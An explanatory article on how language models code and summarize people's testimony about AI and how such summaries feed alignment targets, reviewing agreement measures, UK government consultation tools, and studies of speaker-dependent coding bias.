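# The accuracy of machine summaries of human testimony used as AI training targets

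## How spoken and written answers become something a model is trained on

Companies that build AI systems have begun to ask large numbers of people open-ended questions about what they want from AI and how it should behave. This testimony, meaning what people say in their own words, comes as interviews, survey comments, replies to consultations, or written reasons for preferring one response to another. A team can take months to read it by hand, so language models increasingly do the reading. In December 2025 an AI interviewer talked with 80,508 people for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked responses and explained their choices, and researchers and a reasoning model turned the results into proposed changes to the company's rules for model behavior.

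Some of this material ends up in an alignment target, the statement or signal that developers train a model to satisfy. A target can be a principle, a rule in a specification, a rubric or a reward. Turning testimony into a target takes several steps, nearly all of which are meant to shorten the text. Someone who reads only the finished principle cannot tell whether an analyst left out a condition because few people held it or a model's summary omitted it by mistake.

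Fidelity is the degree to which a code, summary or rule preserves what respondents said, how many said it and how firmly. It doesn't depend on whether the right people were interviewed. Anthropic's interviewees were all Claude users, so even a flawless reading of their interviews would yield only the views of Claude users. The accuracy of machine summaries depends on whether the coder understood each person correctly and whether the summary condensed all the answers together fairly.

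### From the question to the transcript

Take an invented respondent, Ines, who lives an hour from the nearest hospital. An interviewer asks her how an AI system should respond when someone wants medical advice. She answers:

> "I've used it at night when the surgery was shut, and it calmed me down. It was right about my grandson's rash, too. But it should never tell anyone what dose to take. My sister would just take it. Unless there's honestly no doctor to be had, then I suppose something's better than nothing. Wonderful, so that's my doctor now."

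That is a good experience, a flat prohibition, a reason for it, an exception, and a closing remark she makes in a weary voice.

Some of the condensing happens before Ines answers, because the question deliberately excludes her views on AI in schools or jobs. How much she reveals about medicine depends on the follow-up questions. Anthropic (2025) described an interviewer model that drafts a plan from the research goals. Human researchers edit the plan, and the model then holds a conversation of 10 to 15 minutes, adapting as it goes. In the larger study, many people began by talking about productivity and mentioned time with their families only when the interviewer asked why they wanted it. Without that question, a coder would have filed their answers under work. For Ines, the missing follow-up might be whether "no doctor to be had" means at three in the morning or in a country without clinics.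 Anthropic also warned that people who know an AI is interviewing them about AI may answer differently than they would to a human.

The transcript then leaves out the sound of her voice. Anthropic's interviews were text-only, and the company listed the absence of tone, facial expression and body language as a limitation. Researchers also deliberately remove identifying details, which may include the mention of her grandson. But no one intends to lose the weariness in her last sentence, and without it "Wonderful, so that's my doctor now" could pass for praise.

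### Coding: fixed lists and labels that emerge

In this setting, coding means assigning labels to passages or responses according to what they say, not programming. The codebook is the list of labels and their definitions.

Researchers can fix the codebook before they read any responses. If the list contains "convenience", "wrong advice" and "privacy", a coder assigns the first two to Ines's answer. A fixed list makes counts comparable across groups and years, but it has no place for a view that its designers did not expect. Ines's actual worry is about people like her sister, who will follow the machine's advice even when it is wrong, and "wrong advice" does not quite cover that. Coders can instead develop the labels as they read, attaching short descriptions to passages and gradually grouping them into broader themes. They are then more likely to notice Ines's concern about her sister,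 though another team that read other responses first might have drawn up a different list.

Analysts often mix the two approaches. According to the UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), social researchers usually draw themes from a sample of responses, turn them into a codebook and apply it to the rest. The department's guidance recommends a sample of 100 to 200 responses. Some researchers instead keep reading until they find no new themes.

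Machine pipelines split the same work into theme generation, which lists the themes in the responses, and theme mapping, which identifies which of those themes each response mentions. If theme generation misses the theme of people who obey too readily, theme mapping cannot assign it to Ines. Partly for this reason, the Department for Transport puts its compulsory human review after theme generation and tolerates some error in the mapping.

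*Consult*, a record that the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in May 2025, describes one such pipeline. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, first expands the consultation question with background. It then labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, extracts topics from batches of responses sorted by that label, and merges overlapping topics. Next, it rewrites topics to remove wording that implies a stance. Finally, it maps the neutral topics back onto each response and gives a reason for each choice.

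The wording is deliberately neutral so that supporters and opponents can share a topic. Ines's view that "AI should never state a dose" becomes something like "medication dosing". Only the agree-or-disagree label can then record her opposition, and that label applies to her whole response. She approves of reassurance at night and disapproves of doses, though not always, so whichever label the model picks will be wrong about part of what she said.

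Researchers also choose how many labels each person can receive. Anthropic's classifiers put each interviewee's hopes into one primary category but allowed several labels for concerns, because people tended to voice more than one concern (2.3 on average). The single-category rule would, by design, omit whatever Ines hoped for second.

### Agreement between coders is not correctness

Analysts usually check coding by having two people label the same text. Reliability is how consistently two coders, or one coder on two occasions, label it, and it is seldom perfect. In DSIT's test, two policy advisers who coded the same consultation responses agreed on the themes only 62% of the time. This figure understates their agreement, because a response can have several themes and the scoring gave no credit for partial matches.

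Validity is whether the label or summary captures what the person meant. Suppose two coders read Ines's last sentence in the transcript and both mark it "positive about AI as a doctor". They agree perfectly, but both are wrong because they couldn't hear her say it. A third coder with the same transcript would probably make the same mistake.

The difference between reliability and accuracy matters more with machines, because a model's repeated labels match so easily. In a 2023 test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, cited by the Department for Transport, Gilardi and colleagues found about 97% agreement between the model's own repeated labels at a low randomness setting, against 79% between trained human annotators. The model was also more accurate than crowd workers on several of the tasks, but the 97% figure is evidence only of reliability. The department's tool runs several models and keeps a theme for a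 response only if most of them assign it, which improved its results. This voting removes random errors but not a misreading that all the models share.

Validity is harder to measure because there is rarely an answer key. Summaries are usually compared with codes assigned by people instead. The department's evaluators concede that these comparisons are contestable, because experts can legitimately disagree and human coders also make mistakes. Ines is best placed to say what she meant, but most pipelines don't include a step for checking with her.

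### Counts, summaries and principles

Once coded, Ines's answer is a mark in a few columns. Suppose 1,000 people answered and 310 of them mentioned dosing. The count deliberately leaves out how each person put it, so her "never" counts the same as someone else's "I'd be a bit careful". It also leaves out which views came from the same person, unless an analyst checks. The count is wrong, however, if the mapping step missed people who raised dosing in unusual words. The total is then too low, with no sign of the error.

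The summary turns the columns back into sentences. It might read, "Some respondents welcomed AI health advice outside clinic hours, while others had concerns about dosing." Each half is defensible, but together they describe two separate groups, and Ines belonged to both. Anthropic reported this pattern in its interviews, where hope and alarm mostly occurred together in the same person. The sentence also softens "never" to "concerns" and omits her exception.

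To guide training, someone must then turn the summary, or the statements behind it, into an instruction. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) shows that this takes a lot of editing even when no model is involved. Participants wrote statements about how an AI should behave and voted on one another's. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, then ranked the remaining 275 statements by support across opinion groups. They stopped at 95 distinct ideas to match the number in the developer's existing constitution. They merged similar statements by hand so that an idea would not gain weight just because many people had submitted it. Then they reworded the statements to fit the training format, changing "AI should be respectful", for example, to "Choose the response that is most respectful". The paper lists the selection, merging and rewording as potential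 threats to validity. To reduce the risk from merging, the researchers had several people do it independently.

The format itself can change what an answer means. Ines asked for a prohibition, but in this format her answer becomes "Choose the response that is most careful about medication doses". That instruction only compares responses, so if both candidates name a dose, one of them is still chosen.

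A specification, a longer document of rules for model behavior, handles firmness differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. Ines used both "never," which sounds like a hard rule, and "unless," which sounds like a default, so a drafter with only the summary would have to guess which she meant. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully match the intended behavior the specification describes, since training may lag behind the text and a model may generalize from training in unplanned ways.

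### Three ways to turn text or judgments into training

**A reward model** is a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers usually train it on comparisons, in which a person sees two responses, A and B, and picks one. A common assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores r to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead for A means A should be chosen about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the recorded choices. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. If Ines picks the response that withholds the dose, the data include her choice but not her reasons. If that response was also shorter, a single comparison cannot show which feature she cared about. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models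 trained on preferences tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting.

**A constitution** is a written set of principles that stands in for many of those human choices. In the original method, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model answers harmful requests, criticizes its answers in light of a principle and rewrites them, and the developers train on the rewrites. In the next stage, a model receives a conversation, two candidate responses and one of 16 principles drawn at random, and judges which response fits the principle better. Bai and colleagues generated 182,831 such comparisons and used them, together with human judgments of helpfulness, to train a reward model. Training therefore relies on a model's interpretation of each principle. When the judging model reasoned step by step, it became nearly certain every time, so the researchers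 limited its probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. Very short constitutions leave more to interpretation, and *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes it as a significant drawback that they leave important moral questions to an opaque model. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind them, and Claude uses that document to produce training conversations and to rank possible responses. This probably makes it harder to trace the effect of any one sentence from the public.

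**A rubric** is a checklist for judging a response, often written for one particular prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes rubric rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no automatically checkable answer. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues tested, each criterion j has a weight w_j, and a judging model marks it as met (c_j = 1) or not (c_j = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

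reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. A rubric for medical questions might have one criterion of each kind, with Ines's point, "avoids stating a dose", as the pitfall. A response that states a dose but meets the other criteria would score 2.0 / 2.9, or 0.69. If a summary had understated her point and led the drafter to mark it as optional, the same response would score 2.0 / 2.3, or 0.87.

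The material a rubric's writer works from also affects the results. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models (o3-mini and GPT-4o) write rubrics, then used them to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the trained model scored 35.9% when the rubric writers had seen reference answers and 32.0% when they had not. Training with human-written rubrics gave 34.8%. The reference answers came from experts or stronger models and recorded no public views, so the parallel with testimony is loose. But the result suggests that a model drafting rubrics about medical advice would do better if it were given what Ines said than if it relied on its own idea of a good answer.

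## How closely language models agree with human coders

Researchers can use several measures of how closely a model's labels match a person's, and the same labels can look excellent on one measure and poor on another.

### Four measures and a rare code

Raw agreement is the share of decisions on which two coders match. With a codebook of 20 themes, each coder makes 20 yes-or-no decisions per response, and nearly all of them are "no".

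Cohen's kappa subtracts the matches that chance would produce. If p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected from two coders who hand out labels at random but at their usual rates, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead and can handle more than two coders. It compares the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

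α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

The F1 score ignores labels that neither coder assigned. For a single response, it is twice the number of labels the coders share, divided by the total number the two of them assigned. If a machine assigns themes A and B and a person assigns A, B and C, F1 is 4/5, or 0.8. Multi-label F1 is the average of these scores over all responses.

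Now suppose the codebook has a label for Ines's worry about people like her sister, who do whatever the machine tells them. Out of 1,000 responses, a human coder and the model each give this label to 50, but only 20 responses get it from both. The coder and the model disagree on 60 responses, so raw agreement is 94%. Two coders who each use a label 5% of the time would agree on 90.5% of responses by chance (0.05² + 0.95²). Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Alpha is also about 0.37. F1 for this label is 2 × 20 / (50 + 50), or 0.40.

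The machine missed 30 of the 50 people the human coder identified as holding the view. A machine that never used the label would have had higher raw agreement, at 95%. A report that gave only each coder's percentage would show no disagreement, since both put the view at 5%.

Averaging F1 over responses can hide the problem too. Suppose every response also has two common labels that the machine and the human both assign. Then 940 responses score 1, the other 60 score 0.8, and the average is 0.988.

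The Department for Transport points out that kappa penalizes coders when a label is rare, and that it assumes they guess when unsure, which professionals seldom do. The department therefore reports raw agreement alongside kappa. Analysts often call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", though most of that range counts as moderate on a stricter scale.

### Tests of Consult and the Consultation Analysis Tool

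UK officials began testing Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, on live consultations in early 2025. Reviewers see each response next to the themes Consult assigned to it, and tick or untick themes until they are satisfied. The evaluators then score Consult's original themes against the corrected ones.

The first live test used a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers divided up the responses, so only one person checked each answer. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reported a mean F1 of 0.76, with reviewers making no changes to 60% of responses. The only human benchmark was an earlier, unpublished test in which two reviewers scored slightly higher against each other, at 0.81.

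Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), a separate report with the same main title, describes a later and much larger test, on the Department for Work and Pensions' plans to reform disability and health benefits. In this test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to 17 questions. In the first phase, two reviewers independently corrected Consult's labels for 1,000 responses to each question. In the second, a single reviewer corrected up to 5,000 per question. Consult scored 0.816 against the single reviewers, who left its labels unchanged for 73% of responses. The paired reviewers scored 0.710 against each other and gave identical labels to 65% of responses. In a further check of 3,400 responses after the consultation closed, Consult scored 0.849.

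The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, also used Consult. The UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports Consult's F1 scores as 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other. These scores come from a sample of the answers that followed the questionnaire. The commission had policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups one by one (Independent Water Commission, 2025).

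The Department for Transport evaluated its own Consultation Analysis Tool, which runs on Google's Gemini models, in blind tests and in live use. In the blind tests, people coded responses without seeing the tool's output. The tool scored an F1 of 0.75 and a kappa of 0.71 over 9,098 responses to 11 questions, with F1 ranging from 0.62 to 0.90 by question. In live use, researchers edited the tool's labels for 720 responses to seven other questions, and the tool scored an F1 of 0.93 and a kappa of 0.91.

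The tool's lists of themes showed a similar gap. In the blind tests, it found 124 of the 165 themes that people had drawn up, a recall of 75%, and half of the themes it proposed matched nothing on the human lists. A language model matched the themes, with an F1 score of 0.8 against human judgments. When reviewers started from the tool's list, on a largely different set of 32 questions, recall was 90%.

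### What happens when reviewers start from the machine's answer

Incubator for AI concluded that Consult's labels were more similar to reviewers' labels than the reviewers' labels were to each other. Each reviewer started with Consult's labels and changed some, so this result is less impressive than if they had worked from scratch. When two people separately edit the same draft, their versions tend to differ more from each other than from the draft, because each version contains changes the other lacks. This can happen even with a mediocre draft, as long as the editors make few changes.

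A rough calculation shows that editing could easily produce the drop from 73% to 65%, even if Consult were no better at coding than the reviewers. If two reviewers each leave 73% of responses unchanged, and do so independently, both will leave 53% unchanged. They will agree on those, plus any responses they change in the same way. The reviewers actually agreed on 65%, so they must often have left the same responses unchanged or made the same corrections.

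The two figures also come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. Results in the evaluation's annex suggest that this matters a lot. Reviewers also checked Consult's coding of responses from a campaign website in the same two phases. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, slightly below the 0.48 they scored against each other. In the second, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. Revised themes or more accepting reviewers seem likelier explanations than Consult becoming twice as good at reading the same campaign's answers, though Incubator for AI found the result encouraging. The change between phases was about four times the size of the headline gap between 0.816 and 0.710.

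The two percentages the UK government announced for water are also not directly comparable. Consult agreed with "one or both" groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time, but it is easier to match either of two groups than one in particular. A third human group that agreed with each of the others exactly 55% of the time could match at least one of them on up to 78% of responses.

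People also defer to existing labels from other people, as the Department for Transport inadvertently showed while preparing its human-coded data. Two of its researchers independently coded 50 answers to one question and reached a kappa of 0.77. For two other questions, each researcher coded the answers alone and the other then reviewed a tenth of them, and their agreement was 0.99.

The fairest comparison in any of the government tests is a table near the end of the transport evaluation. It shows how well human coders agreed with one another and how well the tool agreed with coders who had not seen its labels. Three trained crowd workers coded every response to eight questions, and on all eight the tool agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another. On the question that the two government researchers coded, the tool agreed with them clearly less than they agreed with each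 other.

| Test | Coders saw the machine's labels | Machine against person | Person against person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scotland | Yes | F1 0.76 | Not measured |
| Consult, water | Yes | F1 0.79 and 0.82 | F1 0.74 |
| Consult, benefits | Yes | F1 0.816 (second phase) | F1 0.710 (first phase) |
| Consult, benefits campaign, first phase | Yes | F1 0.46 and 0.42 | F1 0.48 |
| Consult, benefits campaign, second phase | Yes | F1 0.86 | Not measured |
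| Transport tool, eight questions, crowd workers | No | Mean kappa 0.50 | Mean kappa 0.46 |
| Transport tool, one question, government researchers | No | Kappa 0.60 | Kappa 0.77 |

The tool did worse in the only blind comparison here with professional researchers, though that comparison is weak evidence because it covered one question with 50 responses. Reviewers could change any of Consult's labels and mostly chose not to, which is decent evidence that the labels were defensible. It doesn't show what those reviewers would have written on a blank form.

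### Rankings and rare themes

Consult's evaluators care more about the order of themes than about exact counts, because policy teams mainly want to know what came up most often. In the benefits test, corrections moved a theme by half a place on average, and only 4 of 140 themes moved more than two places. But the Incubator for AI ranked only themes with at least 5% of the responses to a question, because a few extra mentions can move a smaller theme a long way. That is reasonable for a ranking, but on a question with 5,000 answers, this check would leave out a view that 240 people shared.

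The Scottish test had no such cut-off, and themes moved further in the rankings. On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. Makinson and colleagues judged the overall effect negligible, and illustrated it with the question that had the fewest themes. Even there, the top two themes swapped places. Consult counted 318 mentions of the theme it ranked first, while the reviewers counted 250 and ranked the other theme first.

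Consult also often failed to recognize when a theme was missing from its list. In Scotland, it gave the label "Other", meant for answers that fitted no listed theme, 47 times, while the reviewers gave it 793 times. Reviewers sometimes used the label by mistake or to mark negative comments, and they later felt that most of the missing themes had been in Consult's original list, which they had shortened. In the benefits test, only reviewers could choose "None of the above", and they chose it for 4.5% of responses. Incubator for AI took this as reassurance that no common theme was missing, which seems fair, though about 3,200 answers still made a point that was not on the list.

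The transport tool searches directly for rare themes. The Department for Transport calls them "golden insights", meaning points that only a few respondents made but that matter for policy. After review, the lists for the live consultations contained 749 golden insights, and the tool had found 90% of them.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the department ran no separate blind test for rare themes, and reviewers could add a missing theme only if they read a response that contained it. They read random samples sized to catch themes that appear in at least 5% of responses, which in the department's worked example means 120 responses out of 5,000. A point made by one person in a thousand has about an 11% chance of appearing in a sample of 120. The reviewers would probably have missed any rare view that the tool missed, so the figure mostly measures how many of the themes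 the tool found were kept by reviewers.

### Checks by demographic group

An average can also hide errors that fall mainly on certain people. Incubator for AI compared Consult's results for benefits respondents who reported a disability and those who did not. Mean F1 was 0.819 for those who reported one and 0.815 for those who did not. Reviewers changed 27.0% and 27.6% of their responses, respectively, and used "None of the above" at almost the same rate (4.41% and 4.39%). They used it a little more often for people who preferred not to disclose, at 5.8%, but the overall association with disability status was tiny.

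This check is reassuring about large differences, but it uses the corrected labels as its answer key. If Consult misread disabled respondents in a way that sounded plausible, and reviewers left the labels unchanged, the errors would not lower the F1 scores.

The Department for Transport avoided this by using blind human labels. Using 3,612 answers to three questions, it tested whether F1 varied with age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or main language. Together these characteristics explained almost none of the variation in F1 (adjusted R² of 0.001). Scores were up to 3 points higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white respondents. They were about 1 point lower for people whose main language was not English, a difference the department could not distinguish from noise.

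The sample was a weakness. All the respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, so they could presumably all write reasonably fluent English. Only 7 had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or older, too few to analyze separately. The test also covered only theme mapping, so it could not show whether the tool was more likely to leave some groups' concerns off the list of themes. A study of interviews with Rohingya refugees, covered in the next section, did find errors that depended on the speaker.

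### Newer models and harder codebooks

Consult's reviewers added more labels than they removed. In the benefits test they added 19,047 and removed 6,498, a ratio of almost three to one, and the Scottish reviewers added about twice as many as they removed. Consult therefore appears to assign too few labels.

*Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (van den Berkmortel, Westra and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026) compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a human researcher in applying ten codes to 31 newspaper articles. The models, run in late 2025, assigned 181 and 183 codes respectively, while the researcher assigned 138. GPT-5 used the code "Nurses are (emotionally) exhausted" 38 times, compared with 16 for the researcher, and both models applied it to a hospital spokesperson's remark about paperwork. Agreement with the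 human, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.487 for GPT-5 and 0.507 for Gemini, compared with 0.703 between two humans.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. Newspaper articles are longer than most survey answers and aren't testimony. The researchers also suspect that much of the low agreement came from differences in where coders started and ended a passage. A person might mark three sentences as one passage while a model marked each sentence separately, and alpha counts that as disagreement. Consult doesn't have this problem because it labels whole responses.

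How researchers pose the task to a model probably matters as well. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o about one code at a time, and it wrongly applied codes 57 times and missed them 28 times. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues gave the same model a list of 72 codes and asked for all that applied, and it found only 27% of the codes that humans had assigned.

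Reviewing may also distort the results, because reviewers can notice a missing theme more easily than they can object to one that is arguably there. The transport tool's results fit this. Only 71% of its labels were right when measured against blind coders, but researchers who edited its labels kept 96%. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but reviewers do seem more likely to keep an unnecessary label when they are already looking at it. Consult's three-to-one ratio may therefore be due as much to the reviewers as to Consult.

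The rare-code problem also appears in the medical education study. GPT-4o applied 49 codes to 48 passages from a student focus group, making 2,352 decisions. Agreement with the human coders was 96% and mean kappa was 0.71. But most codes did not apply to most passages, so a coder who applied none would have reached almost 95% agreement. GPT-4o found 94 of the 122 labels that the human coders had assigned.

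For models released in 2026, the most demanding test is the one by Liu and colleagues. Three trained people and five models coded 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. These are requests for help rather than opinions, but they are short, informal and often ambiguous, much like survey comments. The researchers scored agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two coders share by the number of different labels they used between them. (For a single response, a Jaccard score of 0.30 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.46, and 0.52 to about 0.68.)

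The human coders' agreement with each other was 0.52, while the models' agreement with the human coders averaged 0.30. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.34, GPT-5.5 0.33, Claude Opus 4.8 0.32, Claude Haiku 4.5 0.28 and the older GPT-4o 0.23.

The human coders had an advantage because they had gone through three rounds of calibration, in which they discussed borderline cases and settled on shared conventions. The models got only the written definitions. A developer would face the same difficulty with a new codebook, so the handicap is realistic, but it makes the gap between the models and the human coders a poor measure of how well the models read.

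### Codes that emerge from the text

All of that concerns fixed codebooks. A model that writes its own codes is harder to test, because two good lists can differ.

*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human coders on 903 open-ended answers from PhD students across Europe. It used the adjusted Rand index, which compares groupings rather than wording. The index is based on whether both coders grouped or separated each pair of answers, and is 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones. Agreement between GPT-5.4 and the human coders was 0.61 on codes and 0.54 on the broader themes built from those codes. Results varied widely by question. Agreement on codes was high for a general invitation to add anything else (0.85) and low for a question about how to improve students' finances (0.35).

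The paper compares these figures with 0.68 "within humans", which measures how closely each person's themes followed that same person's codes. Only one person coded each question, so the study has no measure of how well two people would have agreed. The coders all approved of GPT-5.4's output when they saw it afterwards, but seeing the machine's answer may have influenced their judgment.

GPT-4o did worse in the medical education study. It wrote 137 codes for the focus group. Two human raters judged that 31% matched a human code, 26% were reasonable alternatives and 42% were unreasonable, either because the text did not support them or because they made no sense. GPT-4o also missed 21 of the 49 human codes, including most of those that contrasted the software with real clinical work. The instructions may have caused some of the unreasonable codes, because they required one to three codes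 for every passage, even those only a few words long.

The results of these two studies aren't directly comparable, because one study scored groupings of survey answers and the other had people judge individual codes from a single conversation among four students. Newer models may still explain the difference between the results.

### Why agreement is not validity

Models seem to do as well as crowd workers or a large pool of reviewers when the themes are already agreed, fairly explicit and common. Trained coders who have worked out a codebook together still agree with each other more than models agree with them, at least in the blind tests. No blind comparison is yet good enough to show that models match people on rare themes or on codes that emerge from the text.

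Lower agreement with human coders doesn't necessarily mean worse coding. Liu and colleagues showed an expert in education 855 pairs of code sets, each pair for the same message, without revealing who or what had produced them. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. When the expert preferred one of these, it was the human's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall, two models ranked above two of the three people. For several codes, the expert rejected a reading that the human coders had agreed on and preferred the model's.

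A model that scored 0.30 for agreement with human coders, who scored 0.52 among themselves, could still produce codes that an independent expert liked as much as theirs. The humans' higher agreement probably came in part from habits, good and bad, that they had picked up together. Only one expert compared the codes, and preferring one set doesn't make it correct. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of treating agreement scores as measures of quality.

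*Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025) reported the mismatch earlier, in a small test. Three experts and six small open models wrote codes for 15 sentences, and the experts then rated the results. Some models came closer to the reference codes than the people did but received lower ratings.

Agreement between models doesn't show that their labels are correct. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to code 756 survey answers. It accepted the labels directly when all three models agreed completely, which was 58.9% of the time, but noted that this established reliability, not validity. A model's own confidence is no better a guide to whether a label is correct. The Department for Transport hoped to use confidence to identify doubtful labels, but the model was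 almost certain about every decision the department tested, including ones that reviewers considered wrong.

Comparing a model's coding with that of an independent expert who works blind is a better test of validity than any of these scores, although researchers disagree about whether a single correct reading exists (discussed in a later section). But the expert is also interpreting the testimony, and none of these tests asked the respondents what they meant.

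## Coding errors that depend on who is speaking

A model that overlooks a quarter of the people who hold a view will undercount them. If it overlooks a random quarter, differences between groups will look smaller than they are but keep the same direction. If it mostly overlooks people who talk in a particular way, the error is differential, meaning its rate depends on who is speaking, and two groups can appear to disagree when they don't.

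### How equal opinions become an unequal count

Two rates determine what a coder's count for a label will look like. One is recall, the share of people holding the view whom the coder picks up. The other is the false-positive rate, the share of people who don't hold the view but get the label anyway. Then

observed share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose 30% of people in Ines's rural district share her worry that some people will do whatever a machine tells them, and so do 30% of people in the nearest city. City respondents tend to use the codebook's own words, such as "relying on it too much". Ines's neighbors tell stories about their relatives. The model wrongly gives the label to 5% of everyone else in both places, but its recall is 0.9 in the city and 0.6 in the country. Its counts are:

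City: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 30.5%

Country: 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 21.5%

The nine-point gap is not real, but anyone reading these figures would conclude that rural people worry less about this. Interviewing more people makes the problem worse. A nine-point gap could easily be chance with 100 respondents in each place, but with 1,000 in each it is more than four standard errors wide and would be statistically significant on any conventional test.

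Errors that affect both places equally are less dangerous for comparisons. In that case the formula implies that

observed gap = (recall − false-positive rate) × true gap

If recall is 0.75 and the false positive rate is 5% in every group, a true gap of 10 points shows up as 7. The measured gap is too small but has the right sign, and no gap appears where there was none. When recall differs between groups, the measured gap can have the wrong sign or appear where there is none. If 40% of rural people held the view, the model would still code only 27% of them as holding it, a lower share than in the city.

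Even with equal error rates across groups, a count can be badly wrong, especially for a rare view. If only 2% of people held the view, a model with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 5% would estimate that 6.7% did, and nearly three-quarters of the people it labeled as holding the view would not hold it. Conducting more interviews would not correct these errors.

A model's errors may vary with language style and demographic group, among other things, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026). Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that such errors can exaggerate or even reverse a relationship between variables, whereas purely random errors tend to weaken it.

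### Interviews with refugees and their hosts

The clearest evidence of coding errors that depend on who is speaking in real interviews comes from *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023). The study analyzed transcripts of 2,407 interviews in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. A typical interview had about 13 questions, with answers of about 14 words each.

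Trained sociologists read some of the transcripts closely, built a codebook from them, and coded 789 interviews by hand. The codes make fairly subtle distinctions, such as between an "ambition" (wanting a child to become a doctor) and an "aspiration" (wanting the child to live with dignity). Other codes record whether the parent has the money, knowledge or ability to achieve these goals. The study used 19 of the 25 codes, with a yes-or-no decision on each one for every answer.

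The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 2, all from 2023. For each code, they gave the model a detailed definition and four worked examples, and asked it to explain its interpretation before choosing a label. They also trained a small conventional classifier for each code on the sociologists' labels, a method they call iQual. On interviews held out from training, the classifiers reached a mean F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.30 for both versions of Llama 2. Raw accuracy was 97% for the classifiers and 91% for GPT-3.5, but rare codes inflate this measure.

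To test for differential error, Ashwin and colleagues used a regression to check whether each model's mistakes could be predicted from facts about the parent, such as refugee status, age, sex, education, income, number of children and history of trauma. If the mistakes had nothing to do with the speaker, these facts should not predict them. For the small classifiers, the researchers found a significant relationship for one code out of 19, which is about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. They found strong evidence of a relationship for many of the codes when they tested the language models.

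That test shows that the errors depended on the speaker. To see how much this matters, the researchers compared the conclusions an analyst would draw from each set of labels. In the sociologists' codes, refugees were more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their child, and the difference was statistically significant. With GPT-3.5's labels, the difference disappeared and the estimate changed sign. In GPT-3.5's labels, parents also expressed low ambitions significantly more often when their eldest child was a boy. The sociologists' codes showed no such difference, and when the researchers used the small classifiers to extend those codes to more interviews, they found weak evidence of the reverse.

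The language models also assigned most codes too often, and the excess was far greater for some codes than for others. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones. In GPT-3.5's labels the ratio was about 3, which would have led a reader to think these parents' hopes were much more secular than they were.

### Why simpler models did better

Ashwin and colleagues attribute the language models' errors to associations learned from training text, very little of which comes from people like these parents. A small classifier has no such associations because it learns only how these sociologists applied each code to these interviews.

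It also learns how rare each code is. The language models had little chance to learn this because they judged every answer separately, and in the published prompt for religious aspirations, two of the four worked examples fit the label. A model that took those examples as typical would use the label far too often. This could explain some of the over-coding, but not why the mistakes differed between refugees and hosts.

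Translation might explain some of that difference. The language models read machine translations into English, and the answers that refugees gave in Rohingya had already been translated into Bengali. The extra step could have garbled refugees' answers more than hosts'. A classifier trained on these interviews could learn to handle such errors, while a general-purpose model given four examples probably could not.

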